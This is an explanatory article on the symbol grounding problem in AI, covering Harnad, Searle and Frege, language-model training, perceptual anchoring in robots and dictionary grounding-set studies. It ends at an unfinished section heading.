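# Symbol grounding in AI: linking symbols to perception and understanding what they mean

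## The symbol grounding problem and its two senses

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine can be about things in the world. It belongs to the philosophy of mind and cognitive science as much as to artificial intelligence. A symbol here is a token, such as a word or a program identifier, whose shape has no natural connection to what it stands for. The word "cup", for example, does not look like a cup. The thing, kind or property that a symbol stands for is its referent.

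Suppose someone tells a robot in a kitchen to fetch the cup. The robot finds a bowl, a jar and the cup on the counter, picks up the cup and brings it back. After watching a few such errands, most people would say that the word "cup" in the robot's program is linked to cups, but many of them would hesitate to say that the robot knows what "cup" means.

Robots that do this kind of errand exist. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot directed by GPT Astra, a model that handles both images and language. In a kitchen new to the system, a person told the robot that they had forgotten their medicine and asked for it. The medicine was out of view, so the system located it in camera frames it had stored earlier, and the robot went and got it. The system connected the word "medicine" to the right object, at least well enough to fetch it.

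Weak grounding is a reliable working link between a symbol and what the system perceives or acts on. The link may be to one particular object, such as Anna's cup, or to everything a general word like "cup" covers. In strong grounding, a symbol means something to the system itself, so that the system understands it. An engineer can test a cup-fetching robot for weak grounding by setting out cups it has never encountered, dimming the lights and counting the successful fetches. The count does much less to settle whether the robot has strong grounding, because someone could accept every success and still doubt that the robot understands anything. The terms for this division vary. For example, *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) distinguishes an "easy" problem of reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning from a "hard" problem of explaining how physics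 gives rise to meaning at all.

### Harnad's symbol systems and the dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was challenging a view that had prevailed in cognitive theory for decades, that the mind is a symbol system and thinking is the manipulation of symbols. To do so, he defined a symbol system strictly. It has arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes on a tape or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens. They operate purely on the tokens' shapes, combining simple tokens into longer strings and recombining those. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, meaning that someone can consistently read the tokens as standing for objects and the strings as describing states of affairs.

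Arithmetic is a simple example, which Harnad used in a later encyclopedia entry, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (2003). The numeral "2" does not resemble two of anything. A rule that allows "2" to replace "1 + 1" works by matching marks, so anything that can tell the marks apart could follow it without any idea of number. The results are true when we interpret the marks in the usual way, but that interpretation comes from us. In Harnad's view, the numerals in a running desk calculator are, by themselves, as meaningless as numerals on paper.

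A thermostat is not a symbol system under this definition. It behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no string of tokens that encodes the rule. Harnad required the rule to be explicit because almost anything can be loosely described as following a rule. A true symbol system is special because an interpretation fits all of its parts and every combination of them, though even then the interpretation is not intrinsic to the system.

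Harnad asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a symbol has for the system that uses it. Derived meaning is meaning that a symbol has only because outside interpreters assign it. The words in a printed book are the standard example of derived meaning, since they mean nothing to the book itself. In his 2003 entry, Harnad asks whether a word inside a running computer is more like a word on a page or a word in a head.

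In Harnad's best-known illustration, an English speaker tries to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up 马, not knowing that it means "horse", and finds more characters, perhaps 一种家畜, "a kind of livestock". These are also meaningless shapes to the learner, who looks up 家畜 and finds another string, perhaps containing 动物, "animal", and looks that up too. Because the dictionary is finite, if every word in it is defined by other words in it, the search must eventually return to a word the learner has already looked up. The learner never encounters a horse, a picture of a horse or an English word, but does learn which shapes go with which other shapes, and that knowledge could become very extensive.

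Harnad thought this task was difficult but didn't call it hopeless. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts and secret codes. He argued that they could because they already had a first language and experience of the world, so they knew what sort of thing people write about and could look for patterns that fit. He then considered someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, with no other language and no experience of horses to match the patterns against. He thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces a task more like this one.

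In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call the dictionary an intuition pump, which seems right. The example illustrates that a definition conveys meaning only to readers who already know what some words mean, so definitions cannot be where all meaning starts. It does not prove that relations among symbols, however rich, can never fix what the symbols refer to.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher and a leading defender of the symbolic view, replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that this phrase leaves nearly all of the problem unexplained. Many defenders of the symbolic view pictured the mind as a self-contained symbol processor that needed only some peripheral devices to see. But a camera attached to the kitchen robot delivers only arrays of brightness values. A cup in shadow, a cup seen from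 above and a cup half hidden behind a kettle produce very different arrays, none of them labelled. Something has to work out which arrays come from cups, and Harnad thought that explaining how a system does this was close to explaining cognition itself.

### Searle's room and the demand for understanding

The demand that a machine should *understand* its symbols goes back to the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to claims about programs that answered questions on short stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which marks to hand back when he receives others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people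 outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the marks he hands back "answers". The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story is about a restaurant. When he gets stories in English, he answers equally well and understands every word. Since he has everything in the Chinese case that a program could give a computer, Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running the program. He defended this conclusion against several objections, including the suggestion of putting the program in a robot.

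Searle did not define understanding and thought his argument did not need a definition. He understood English stories fully, French ones less well, German ones even less and Chinese ones not at all, and he took these to be plain facts. He thought we say a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature because we attribute our own purposes to our tools. He meant understanding in the literal sense, in which a person understands a sentence and an adding machine understands nothing. Strong grounding requires understanding in this sense.

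The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a much broader one. The narrow conclusion is that programming a computer could make it appear to understand language without producing real understanding. The broader one is that minds must result from biological processes. The narrow conclusion is enough to raise the problem of strong grounding. Searle later restated his result in terms of consciousness and intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not having a purpose. The encyclopedia points out that the original argument does not directly support this restatement, and somebody could hold that a program produces understanding without producing consciousness.

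Harnad presented the Chinese Room as an example of the symbol grounding problem, but the two raise different questions. Searle asks whether the one who handles the symbols understands them, while Harnad asks how the symbols get their meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress this difference and add that Searle left understanding unexplained. They also use "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than the one given above, for meaning that does not depend on outside interpreters, whether or not the system understands anything. Harnad thought his problem could be solved and sketched a solution, whereas Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that no program could be enough for understanding.

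The difference affects how we judge evidence. Suppose an engineer shows that the kitchen robot can pick out cups without anyone interpreting its output. This bears directly on Harnad's question, because the link between symbol and object no longer depends on a person. Searle could accept the demonstration and still ask whether the robot understands. Harnad himself came to treat the ability to pick out referents as necessary for meaning but possibly not sufficient.

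### Sense and reference

The word "meaning" is ambiguous even when no machines are involved. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus. Yet a person who did not know this could believe that the morning star is lit by the Sun and that the evening star is not. If a name's meaning were only its referent, the beliefs that each is lit by the Sun would have the same content, and nobody could coherently hold one and reject the other. Frege therefore gave each name a sense as well as a reference. The sense contains the way the name presents the thing, here as a light before sunrise or after sunset. Different speakers can grasp the same sense, so it is not a private mental picture, which varies from person to person.

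A link from a symbol to a thing is a matter of reference. If a machine only links both names to Venus, those links don't capture the difference between the names. Still, weak grounding shouldn't be equated with reference, or strong grounding with sense. The machine might find the morning star by searching the eastern sky before dawn and the evening star by searching the western sky after dusk, and those two procedures resemble two senses. Harnad's 2003 entry considers the proposal that a word's meaning is the rule for picking out its referent. It notes that when the rule is made of words ("the UK's current prime minister"), those words need rules of their own, just as the words in a dictionary definition need definitions. Even if a machine had a good search procedure for each name, it would remain an open question whether either name meant anything to it.

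### How a language model learns from text

A text-only language model learns from written text without images, sound or action, so its position looks much like that of the learner with the dictionary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines its basic job as predicting the next word from the words before it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an identification number. These numbers are arbitrary in Harnad's sense; "cup" might be 8,410 and "mug" 212. The model then looks up each number in a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that the model can calculate with, and is called the token's embedding. A neural network transforms the vectors in many successive layers, drawing on the earlier tokens, and produces a probability for every token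 that might come next. In the textbook's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

Training sets the values of the vectors and the network's other adjustable numbers, its weights. At each position k in a training text, the model predicts token k+1 from tokens 1 to k. The penalty at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) stresses that training adds up the errors at all positions, although only the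 last position matters when the model is writing. An algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this on more text. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. For example, "difficult" and "hard" are both used of steep hills and decisions, so their vectors move close together. For this reason Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the vectors are arbitrary in the way that the symbols of older AI programs typically were. But the vectors are still shaped by the pattern of words in text, so the grounding question applies to them too. Developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on pairs of answers where a person or another model has preferred one,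 and on problems whose answers can be checked. In a text-only model this material is also text, but the people who choose between answers use their knowledge of a world the model has never perceived.

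## Attaching a symbol to one perceived object

Weak grounding is simplest when a symbol stands for one particular thing. A robot's planning program might use the symbol "cup-22" for Anna's cup and issue the instruction "pick up cup-22". The program that moves the arm can't act on this instruction alone, because it works with camera data and needs a position in space. The robot has to connect the symbol to the right part of the camera image and maintain that connection as it drives around and people walk in front of the cup. Object anchoring means creating and maintaining this link between a symbol for one object and the percepts of that object. A percept is the data that a system groups together as coming from one perceived thing, such as a region in a camera image.

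Robots that reason with symbols have always needed to link those symbols to the objects they perceive, but for a long time each team built these links differently for its own robot. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, proposed a definition of these links that would fit any such robot and divided the task into three operations: find, track and reacquire.

### The parts of an anchor

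Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, set out a formal version with four parts:

- The symbol system contains a set X of names for individual objects, such as "cup-22", and a set P of predicates, such as "red" and "small". A description of an object lists the predicates that it should satisfy.
- The perceptual system contains a set Π of percepts and a set Φ of attributes. An attribute is a property that the system can measure, with values in some range D. Hue, for instance, runs from 0 to 360 degrees.
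- The predicate grounding relation g specifies which attribute values satisfy which predicates. Formally, it is a set of triples, g ⊆ P × Φ × D. The triple (red, hue, 5°) belongs to g if a hue of 5 degrees counts as red. The triple (red, hue, 120°) does not, because that hue is green.
- An anchor α is the record for one object. At each moment t, α(t) contains the object's symbol, a percept that comes from observing the object, and a signature, which is the system's best current estimate of the object's properties.

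The record needs a time index because a camera keeps producing new percepts, while the name has to stay the same. According to Coradeschi and Loutfi, maintaining this link over time separates anchoring from most pattern recognition. A program that labels each camera frame separately could output "red cup" a hundred times without tracking whether it was the same cup.

As written, g gives only yes-or-no answers, but words like "red" and "small" don't have sharp edges. Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (1999), in *Fuzzy matching of visual cues in an unmanned airborne vehicle*, had already worked out a graded version. They represented each word by a curve B(x), which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value x fits the word. The curve for "red" is at 1 for the reddest hues and slopes down to 0 on either side. They turned each measurement into a curve A(x) as well, with a width that reflects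 its possible error. The match is the area that the two curves share, divided by the area under the word's curve:

match(A, B) = ∫ min{A(x), B(x)} dx / ∫ B(x) dx

They combined the scores s₁ and s₂ for two properties using max(s₁ + s₂ − 1, 0), which gave the best results in their experiments.

The score depends on how much of the word's curve the measurement's curve covers, and is not the probability that a candidate is the right object. A closer look at a car gives a more exact measurement, whose narrower curve covers less of the word's curve, so the score can fall even if the car is the right one. All of Andersson and colleagues' scores dropped in this way after the camera zoomed in. They used the scores only to rank candidates that the camera had measured under comparable conditions.

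### Finding, tracking and reacquiring cup-22

Here is an example with invented numbers. The planner describes cup-22 as red and small, and the robot measures hue and height. "Red" scores 1 for hues within 10 degrees of pure red and falls evenly to 0 at 30 degrees. "Small" scores 1 for heights up to 8 centimetres and falls evenly to 0 at 13 centimetres. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each measurement as exact. The robot looks at the counter and gets two percepts:

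| Percept | Hue | Height | "Red" | "Small" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 12° | 8.5 cm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| π₂ | 16° | 10 cm | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The find operation searches for a percept that fits the symbol's description. With a threshold of 0.7, only π₁ passes. Find creates an anchor that links "cup-22" to π₁ and stores the cup's hue, height and position, which is 1.20 metres along the counter. The arm program can now use that position.

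As the robot drives closer, the cup takes up more of the image, and each frame yields a new percept. The track operation selects the percept that continues the previous one and puts it in the record. After three seconds, the name "cup-22" is attached to a newer percept, and the estimate of the cup's position has improved slightly.

Then someone stands in front of the counter for five seconds. The system no longer has a percept of the cup, but the record keeps the last estimate, so the planner can still make plans about cup-22. Coradeschi and Loutfi point out that it isn't clear, even conceptually, when a system should discard its record of an unseen object. Somebody may have taken the object away, the stored data may be out of date, or the original percept may have been a sensor glitch. In their system, each anchor had a "life" value that decreased when an expected object failed to appear,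 and the system deleted the anchor when the value reached zero. If cup-22 starts with a life of 1 and loses 0.1 per second, it has 0.5 left when the person moves away.

The reacquire operation now compares the visible percepts with the stored signature. This test is stricter than "red and small" because the signature includes the cup's last recorded hue, height and position. One percept has a hue of 12 degrees, a height of 8.5 centimetres and a position of 1.22 metres. It closely matches the signature, so reacquire adds it to the record for cup-22. Without this operation, the robot would treat the cup as a new object and lose the connection to anything Anna had told it about her cup.

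But suppose the person at the counter put Anna's cup in the dishwasher and left an identical one 2 centimetres from where hers had stood. Reacquire gets the same numbers as before and accepts the new cup. The robot then brings Anna the wrong cup under the name cup-22.

The robot can't detect the mistake from its data. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, and neither would a better camera if the cups look the same. The person who swapped the cups and anyone who was watching know about the swap. Anna might notice that a chip in the handle, which the robot never measured, is missing. But the swap would also have fooled a human who looked away for five seconds, so the error is not evidence that the robot lacks understanding.

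It is less obvious why this is an error, since the new cup fits the description "red and small". It is the wrong cup because the people in the house use "cup-22" for Anna's. In a café where any small red cup would do, the same behaviour would be a success. The anchor's history also seems to set a standard, because find originally attached the name to Anna's cup. But only an onlooker could use this history to catch the mistake, because the robot's record would be the same whether or not the cups had been swapped.

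### When several objects fit the description

A robot can also see two similar objects at once. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues studied this problem in *Have another look*, as part of a project on robots that search burnt buildings for dangerous gas bottles. They used the idea of a partial match, which Coradeschi and Saffiotti had introduced in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (2001). Suppose the robot needs the green gas bottle with a mark on it, and it sees two green bottles but no mark. Both match partially, because the mark could be on the far side of either.

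In this situation the robot interrupts its main plan and lists the possibilities: the first bottle has the mark, the second has it, or neither does. It then plans a series of moves to find out which is true, such as driving to other positions and looking again from each. If it finds no candidate, it plans a search of the places it hasn't looked yet.

More looking doesn't help when several bottles match the description completely. The robot can pick any of them if it was told to find *a* gas bottle. But if it was told to find *the* gas bottle, it has already observed every property in the description, so somebody has to supply a more precise one. Broxvall and colleagues did not address how to do that. The swapped cup is worse in one respect, because the robot can't detect the problem as it can when two matching bottles are in view.

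### The traffic aircraft and the office robot

Coradeschi and Saffiotti illustrated their definition with two systems, an unmanned aircraft for traffic surveillance and a mobile robot that navigated an office. The aircraft came from a project at Linköping University in Sweden. *Integration of vision and decision-making in an autonomous airborne vehicle* (Coradeschi, Karlsson and Nordberg, 1999) had described the project in detail. In one test, the aircraft had to look for a red Mercedes near a certain crossing and follow it. A program between the planner and the camera replaced "red" in the request with colour values, "Mercedes" with a length and width, and the name of the crossing with coordinates.

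Two cars matched the description. The system chose one, zoomed in and began to track it. If later measurements showed that the car didn't have the shape of a Mercedes, the system looked for the other car, which by then was out of view. That car had been approaching a crossing, so the system predicted several places where it might be and pointed the camera at each in turn.

In another test, the aircraft was following a car that was about to pass under a bridge while an identical car drove across the top. Moments later, the second car was exactly where the first would have been in the image without the bridge. A tracker that used only appearance and expected position could easily have switched to the wrong car. This system looked up the bridge on a road map, predicted where the first car would come out, and found it again there. This case resembles that of the swapped cup, except that the map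 supplied information the camera could not.

All of these tests ran in simulation. Khanpour, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since built a drone system that detects, classifies and tracks vehicles in real city traffic. It tracks them with Kalman filtering, a standard method that predicts where an object will be and corrects the prediction with the next measurement.

Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrolled corridors and inspected garbage cans with a camera and an electronic nose. Whenever it perceived a can that matched no existing anchor, it created a new anchor with an arbitrary name, without being asked to look for a particular can. They call this operation "acquire". On its first patrol, the robot found two cans, Gar-1 and Gar-2, and recorded the smell of each. Later, its vision system produced a new percept labelled Gar-27, and the anchoring program linked this to Gar-1,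 so the robot still had that can's smell on record even though all the visual data were new. Someone then placed a third can in the corridor and later took it away. The life of that can's anchor ran down, and the system deleted the anchor.

### Learned matching and identical objects

Engineers wrote the matching rules for these early systems by hand. *SAILOR* (González-Santamarta, Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained neural network instead. A mobile robot's camera records colour and depth, and an object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and names its class. The network then compares every new percept with every existing anchor and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the classes agree, how alike the pictures are, how far apart the positions are, how the sizes compare and how much time has passed. The Hungarian method, a standard procedure,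 finds the best overall pairing in which no two percepts share an anchor. If a pair scores above 0.5, the system treats the percept and anchor as the same object and updates the anchor. Any percept left over gets a new anchor.

The team tested the network on pairs of observations from existing datasets. After training on a mixture of indoor scenes and outdoor driving scenes, it judged 99.8% of the indoor pairs and 98.9% of the driving pairs correctly. The driving figure is much less impressive than it looks, because only 1,789 of the 52,806 driving pairs showed the same object, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right 96.6% of the time. The network found 1,292 of the 1,789 true matches, or 72%. It missed the other 497, which would tend to leave the robot with two names for one object. It treated two different objects as one only 68 times. The team also ran SAILOR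 on the robot itself, but described those tests as initial and said the system needed further development.

Learning to compare looks and positions better can't help a system tell apart identical-looking objects that have swapped places. In 2024, Yi, Günther and Hertzberg tried a version of the cup swap in *The Dynamic Anchoring Agent*. They put a power drill in one of two identical boxes and some coloured boards in the other, covered the camera, swapped the boxes and uncovered the camera. Their system identified both boxes correctly. It used a hand-written rule for when an item is inside a container, and it had recorded which contents went with which box.

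This worked only because the boxes' contents differed. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would not be enough if both boxes contained drills. The system would presumably also mix up the boxes' names if the drill were moved to the other box.

They also measured how well the system kept track of which object was which in simulated data, where two containers and two cups moved in and out of view and one cup always stayed inside a container. On a scale where 100 means that every identity is right, the system averaged 74, and the tracker inside it averaged 38 on its own. They scored 84 and 61 respectively on the shortest sequences, and 72 and 24 on the longest. The tracker's errors built up because it could not match an object that returned after a long absence to its earlier track.

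Newer robots often don't need a fixed list of object classes. An open-vocabulary detector finds the parts of an image that match almost any word or phrase, so nobody has to define "medicine" in terms of hue and height. The medicine errand in *HomeBody* required something like the find operation, along with a memory of earlier scenes. The errand didn't test whether the system could keep the user's bottle distinct from someone else's identical one. Some robots have no separate anchor records to inspect, because a single trained network turns images and instructions directly into movements.

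### What an anchoring system takes for granted

When anchoring works, the robot acts on the object its plan is about and keeps what it has learned about that object together, even when it temporarily can't perceive it. A household robot could hardly be useful without this. But the system relies on several things it doesn't produce itself.

People have to define the set of predicates. In the cup example, somebody had to set the upper limit of "small" at 13 centimetres. SAILOR does not need such a rule to recognise a cup, but its detector learned from images that people had chosen and labelled. Its matching network learned from datasets that already recorded which object was which.

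The matching rule also assumes some definition of what makes something the same object. Position is a better clue for a cup on a counter than for a moving car. A smell may identify a garbage can until someone empties it. A designer has to specify which changes an object can go through and still keep its symbol, or the system has to learn this from training examples.

The goal also comes from outside. The robot goes to get cup-22 because Anna asked for it, and the anchor would be the same if she had asked the robot to throw the cup away.

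Adding more knowledge doesn't obviously remove this dependence. In *Knowledge Based Perceptual Anchoring*, Daoutis (2013) connected a smart home's anchoring system to a large knowledge base so that it could combine its perceptions with common-sense facts. This gives a robot more to reason and talk about, but the facts are themselves made of symbols, and we can still ask what connects each symbol to the world. Coradeschi and Loutfi leave general properties such as "blue" and general concepts such as "difficult" outside anchoring. Their framework uses the relation between "red" and certain hues but doesn't explain how a system could come to have it.

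## Learning which things a word applies to

Category grounding is the ability to tell which things a general word such as "cup" applies to and to act on them appropriately. The robot that kept track of cup-22 relied on a programmer to decide which hues count as red and which heights count as small. Harnad wanted to explain how a system could acquire this ability. In 1990 he sketched a solution with three levels of representation, which he illustrated with horses and zebras.

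### Horses, stripes and zebras

A horse casts a pattern of light on an eye or a camera sensor. An iconic representation is an internal copy of this pattern that preserves its shape. A system can lay the copies of two horses over each other and measure how much they differ. This lets it tell the horses apart and judge how alike they are without recognizing them as horses.

Identifying something as a horse is harder. Horses produce endlessly many patterns, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system has to filter the copy and keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a categorical representation. The features it needs depend on the alternatives. If the only other animals are chickens, counting legs is enough, but if there are also donkeys, the system needs something else, perhaps ear length. Harnad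 thought that some of our feature detectors may be inborn but that we must learn most of them. He suggested that a neural network could do this learning by adjusting its weights after feedback on the names it gave.

The name "horse" is a symbol that the system attaches to a categorical representation. Once it has several names like this, it can combine them into a symbolic representation, a string that describes a category in words:

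"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes could use this string to identify a zebra the first time they see one. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words. He thought people must learn some words through their senses alone, but "horse" and "stripes" need not be among them.

### Trial and error, and being told

Direct grounding means learning a category through one's own senses and actions. The learner tries something, gets feedback on whether it was right, and gradually learns to detect the features that matter. Indirect grounding means learning a category from a description in words that are already grounded. Harnad's *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil* (1996) calls direct learning "honest toil" and learning from a description "theft", although the person who shares the knowledge loses nothing.

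Harnad imagined a hungry person surrounded by edible mushrooms and poisonous toadstools. If the person survived eating samples and getting sick from some of them, they would eventually learn to tell the two apart. But somebody who already knew the difference could explain that a toadstool is a white mushroom with red spots. This is faster and safer, and it works as long as the listener can already recognise mushrooms, spots and the two colours.

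The source of a description doesn't need to recognise the things the word applies to. Harnad stresses in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that the defining words have to be grounded only for the learner. People learn words from printed dictionaries, for example, which can't recognise anything. He allows that a language model could teach a grounded learner in the same way, though he denies that the model itself is grounded.

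Trial and error also helps with the problem in the swapped cup example, where the robot had no way to detect its mistake. Someone who eats a toadstool gets sick, so the correction doesn't depend on an onlooker. But learners can only correct mistakes that affect them. Harnad considered a rare toadstool that looks exactly like an edible mushroom and whose only harm is to cause birth defects in the eater's great-grandchildren. The eater would never learn to avoid it. Harnad accepted this and described all categories learned through the senses as provisional and approximate.

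### A simulated contest between toil and theft

Cangelosi and Harnad, in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, compared the two ways of learning in a simulated world. Virtual foragers moved around a grid of 400 cells with 40 mushrooms. They were supposed to eat mushrooms with black spots on top and mark the location of mushrooms with a dark stalk. If a mushroom had both features, they were supposed to eat it, mark its location and return later. Each mushroom also had three irrelevant features that the foragers had to learn to ignore.

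A small neural network controlled each forager. Its eight input units received the direction of the nearest mushroom, the mushroom's five features and up to three calls from another forager. Five units in the middle passed signals to eight output units, which determined the forager's movement, its action and its own call. After each action, an algorithm compared the network's action and call with the correct ones and adjusted the connections. Each generation had 100 foragers, and the 20 most successful had five offspring each. The offspring inherited their parents' initial connections with random changes, but not what the parents had learned.

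For 200 generations, every forager learned by toil when to eat and when to mark, along with the calls EAT and MARK. Foragers in the next ten generations had a second stage of life in which they learned when to return. The toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, while the thieves learned it from the calls alone.

The thieves did better than the toilers. In the last generation, the 20 best foragers in each run correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms if they were thieves and 44.1 if they were toilers. Cangelosi and Harnad also ran ten contests in which the starting population was half thieves and half toilers. The toilers died out in fewer than ten generations.

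To see what learning changed inside the networks, the researchers also treated the activity of the five middle units as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Before learning, the average point for mushrooms to be eaten was 0.57 away from the average point for mushrooms to be marked. Afterwards the distance was 1.47, and the points for mushrooms of the same kind had moved closer together. This is roughly what Harnad's categorical representations require, since learning had enlarged the differences that mattered and reduced the rest.

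The contest is weaker evidence about learning from descriptions. The thieves also got feedback every time they acted, so they weren't just given a definition and left to apply it. They had an easier signal to learn from, with three clean call units instead of five features, three of which were distractions. Because they learned to return without any information about the features, the result doesn't show that they could have recognised the right mushrooms by sight, as the person in the zebra example could. The simulation does show that a learner can benefit from categories that others have already worked out. Cangelosi and Harnad themselves asked whether we could learn much about human language from a "3-bit toy world", and answered that only larger and more realistic models would settle it.

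### How many words have to come first

If definitions can do so much, how few words could someone learn directly and still get all the others from a dictionary? Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, turned this into a problem about graphs. They represented each word as a point and drew an arrow from word u to word v whenever u occurs in the definition of v. If a learner knows a set of words U, one round of looking things up gives

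R(U) = U ∪ {v : every word in the definition of v is in U}

The learner then repeats the procedure with the larger set until it stops growing. If the final set contains the whole dictionary, U is a grounding set. A minimal grounding set is one with the fewest possible words.

Here is an invented dictionary of eight words. We assume that the learner already knows grammatical words such as "someone", "with" and "not".

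| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| parent | someone with a child |
| child | someone with a parent |
| male | not female |
| female | not male |
| mother | a female parent |
| father | a male parent |
| grandmother | a parent's mother |
| orphan | a child without a mother or father |

A learner who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the dictionary. Looking up "orphan" leads to "child", then to "parent", and then back to "child". If the learner already knows "parent" and "female" from experience, the first round of definitions adds "child", "male" and "mother". The second adds "father" and "grandmother", and the third adds "orphan". The dictionary has two separate circles, parent–child and male–female, and the learner needs only one word from each. Someone who starts with "male" and "female" learns nothing further, because they still know neither "parent" nor "child".

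Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that, in any dictionary, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If the learner knows no word in some circle, they can't learn any of its words from definitions, because each definition uses another word in the circle. If the learner knows a word in every circle, the unknown words can't form a circle among themselves, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. After learning that word, the learner can find another, until none are left. Our toy dictionary has four minimal grounding sets, since the learner can choose either word from each circle.

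Finding a minimal set in a large dictionary is much harder. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast in every case. But we can narrow the search by repeatedly deleting words that appear in no remaining definition, since they can't be part of a circle. In the toy dictionary, this removes "orphan" and "grandmother" first, then "mother" and "father". The four remaining words are the kernel, which contains every minimal grounding set.

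The 2008 paper gave no figures for real dictionaries. Its only worked example was a toy dictionary of 15 words, which needed five. The following year, Picard, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space*, reported kernels of 1,725 words out of 19,053 in a Cambridge dictionary and 2,001 out of 23,998 in a Longman one, but could not yet compute the minimal sets. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, managed to do so for new versions of those two graphs, and came close for two larger dictionaries:

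| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly minimal) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly minimal) |

In each dictionary, about 1.5% of the words or slightly less could define all the rest. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries aimed to write every definition with a basic vocabulary of 2,000 words, but didn't quite keep to it. The computed sets are far smaller. Each dictionary also has a huge number of minimal sets, so there is no single list of 373 words that everyone would have to learn first.

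### What the numbers leave out

These figures depend on drastic simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. Blondin Massé and colleagues had illustrated the trouble this can cause with a definition of "dominant" as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes". The Longman dictionary lists 16 meanings of "scale", and the musical one isn't the most common. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*, tried to separate meanings with software that translates each definition into a graph of numbered concepts. "Admonish", for example, has one number for warning someone against doing something and another for scolding them. But when several definitions ended up with the same label, Goulet and colleagues also kept only the first.

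The dictionary studies also ignored grammar and word order. Their method would treat "a parent's mother" and "a mother's parent" as the same definition, although the second also covers grandfathers.

Knowing every word in a definition may not be enough to recognise the thing it defines. The toy dictionary that Blondin Massé and colleagues used defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit". A learner who knows "red" and "fruit" can reach both words in the graph, but can't tell an apple from a tomato. Real dictionaries do better, but they acknowledge that definitions rarely give all the conditions for identifying something. However, people often understand a definition without knowing every word in it, so the number of words someone needs could be lower or higher than the figures in the table.

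The graph also doesn't show whether anyone could learn the starting words through their senses. Nobody can tell that a stranger is a parent by looking at them. In the four real dictionaries, between 51% and 84% of the words in the small grounding sets came from the kernel's core, which is mostly one large block of words that all help to define one another. On average, people rate core words as no more concrete than the words outside the kernel. People do learn kernel words earlier in life, which fits the idea that these words come first, but children could learn them early for other reasons, such as hearing them often.

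Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues didn't think that anybody actually learns one minimal set of words by experience and all the others from definitions. They expected people to combine the two throughout their lives. I think the dictionary studies show that, in principle, only a small share of words would need direct grounding, but leave open how large that share is for a real learner.

### Words that no detector fits

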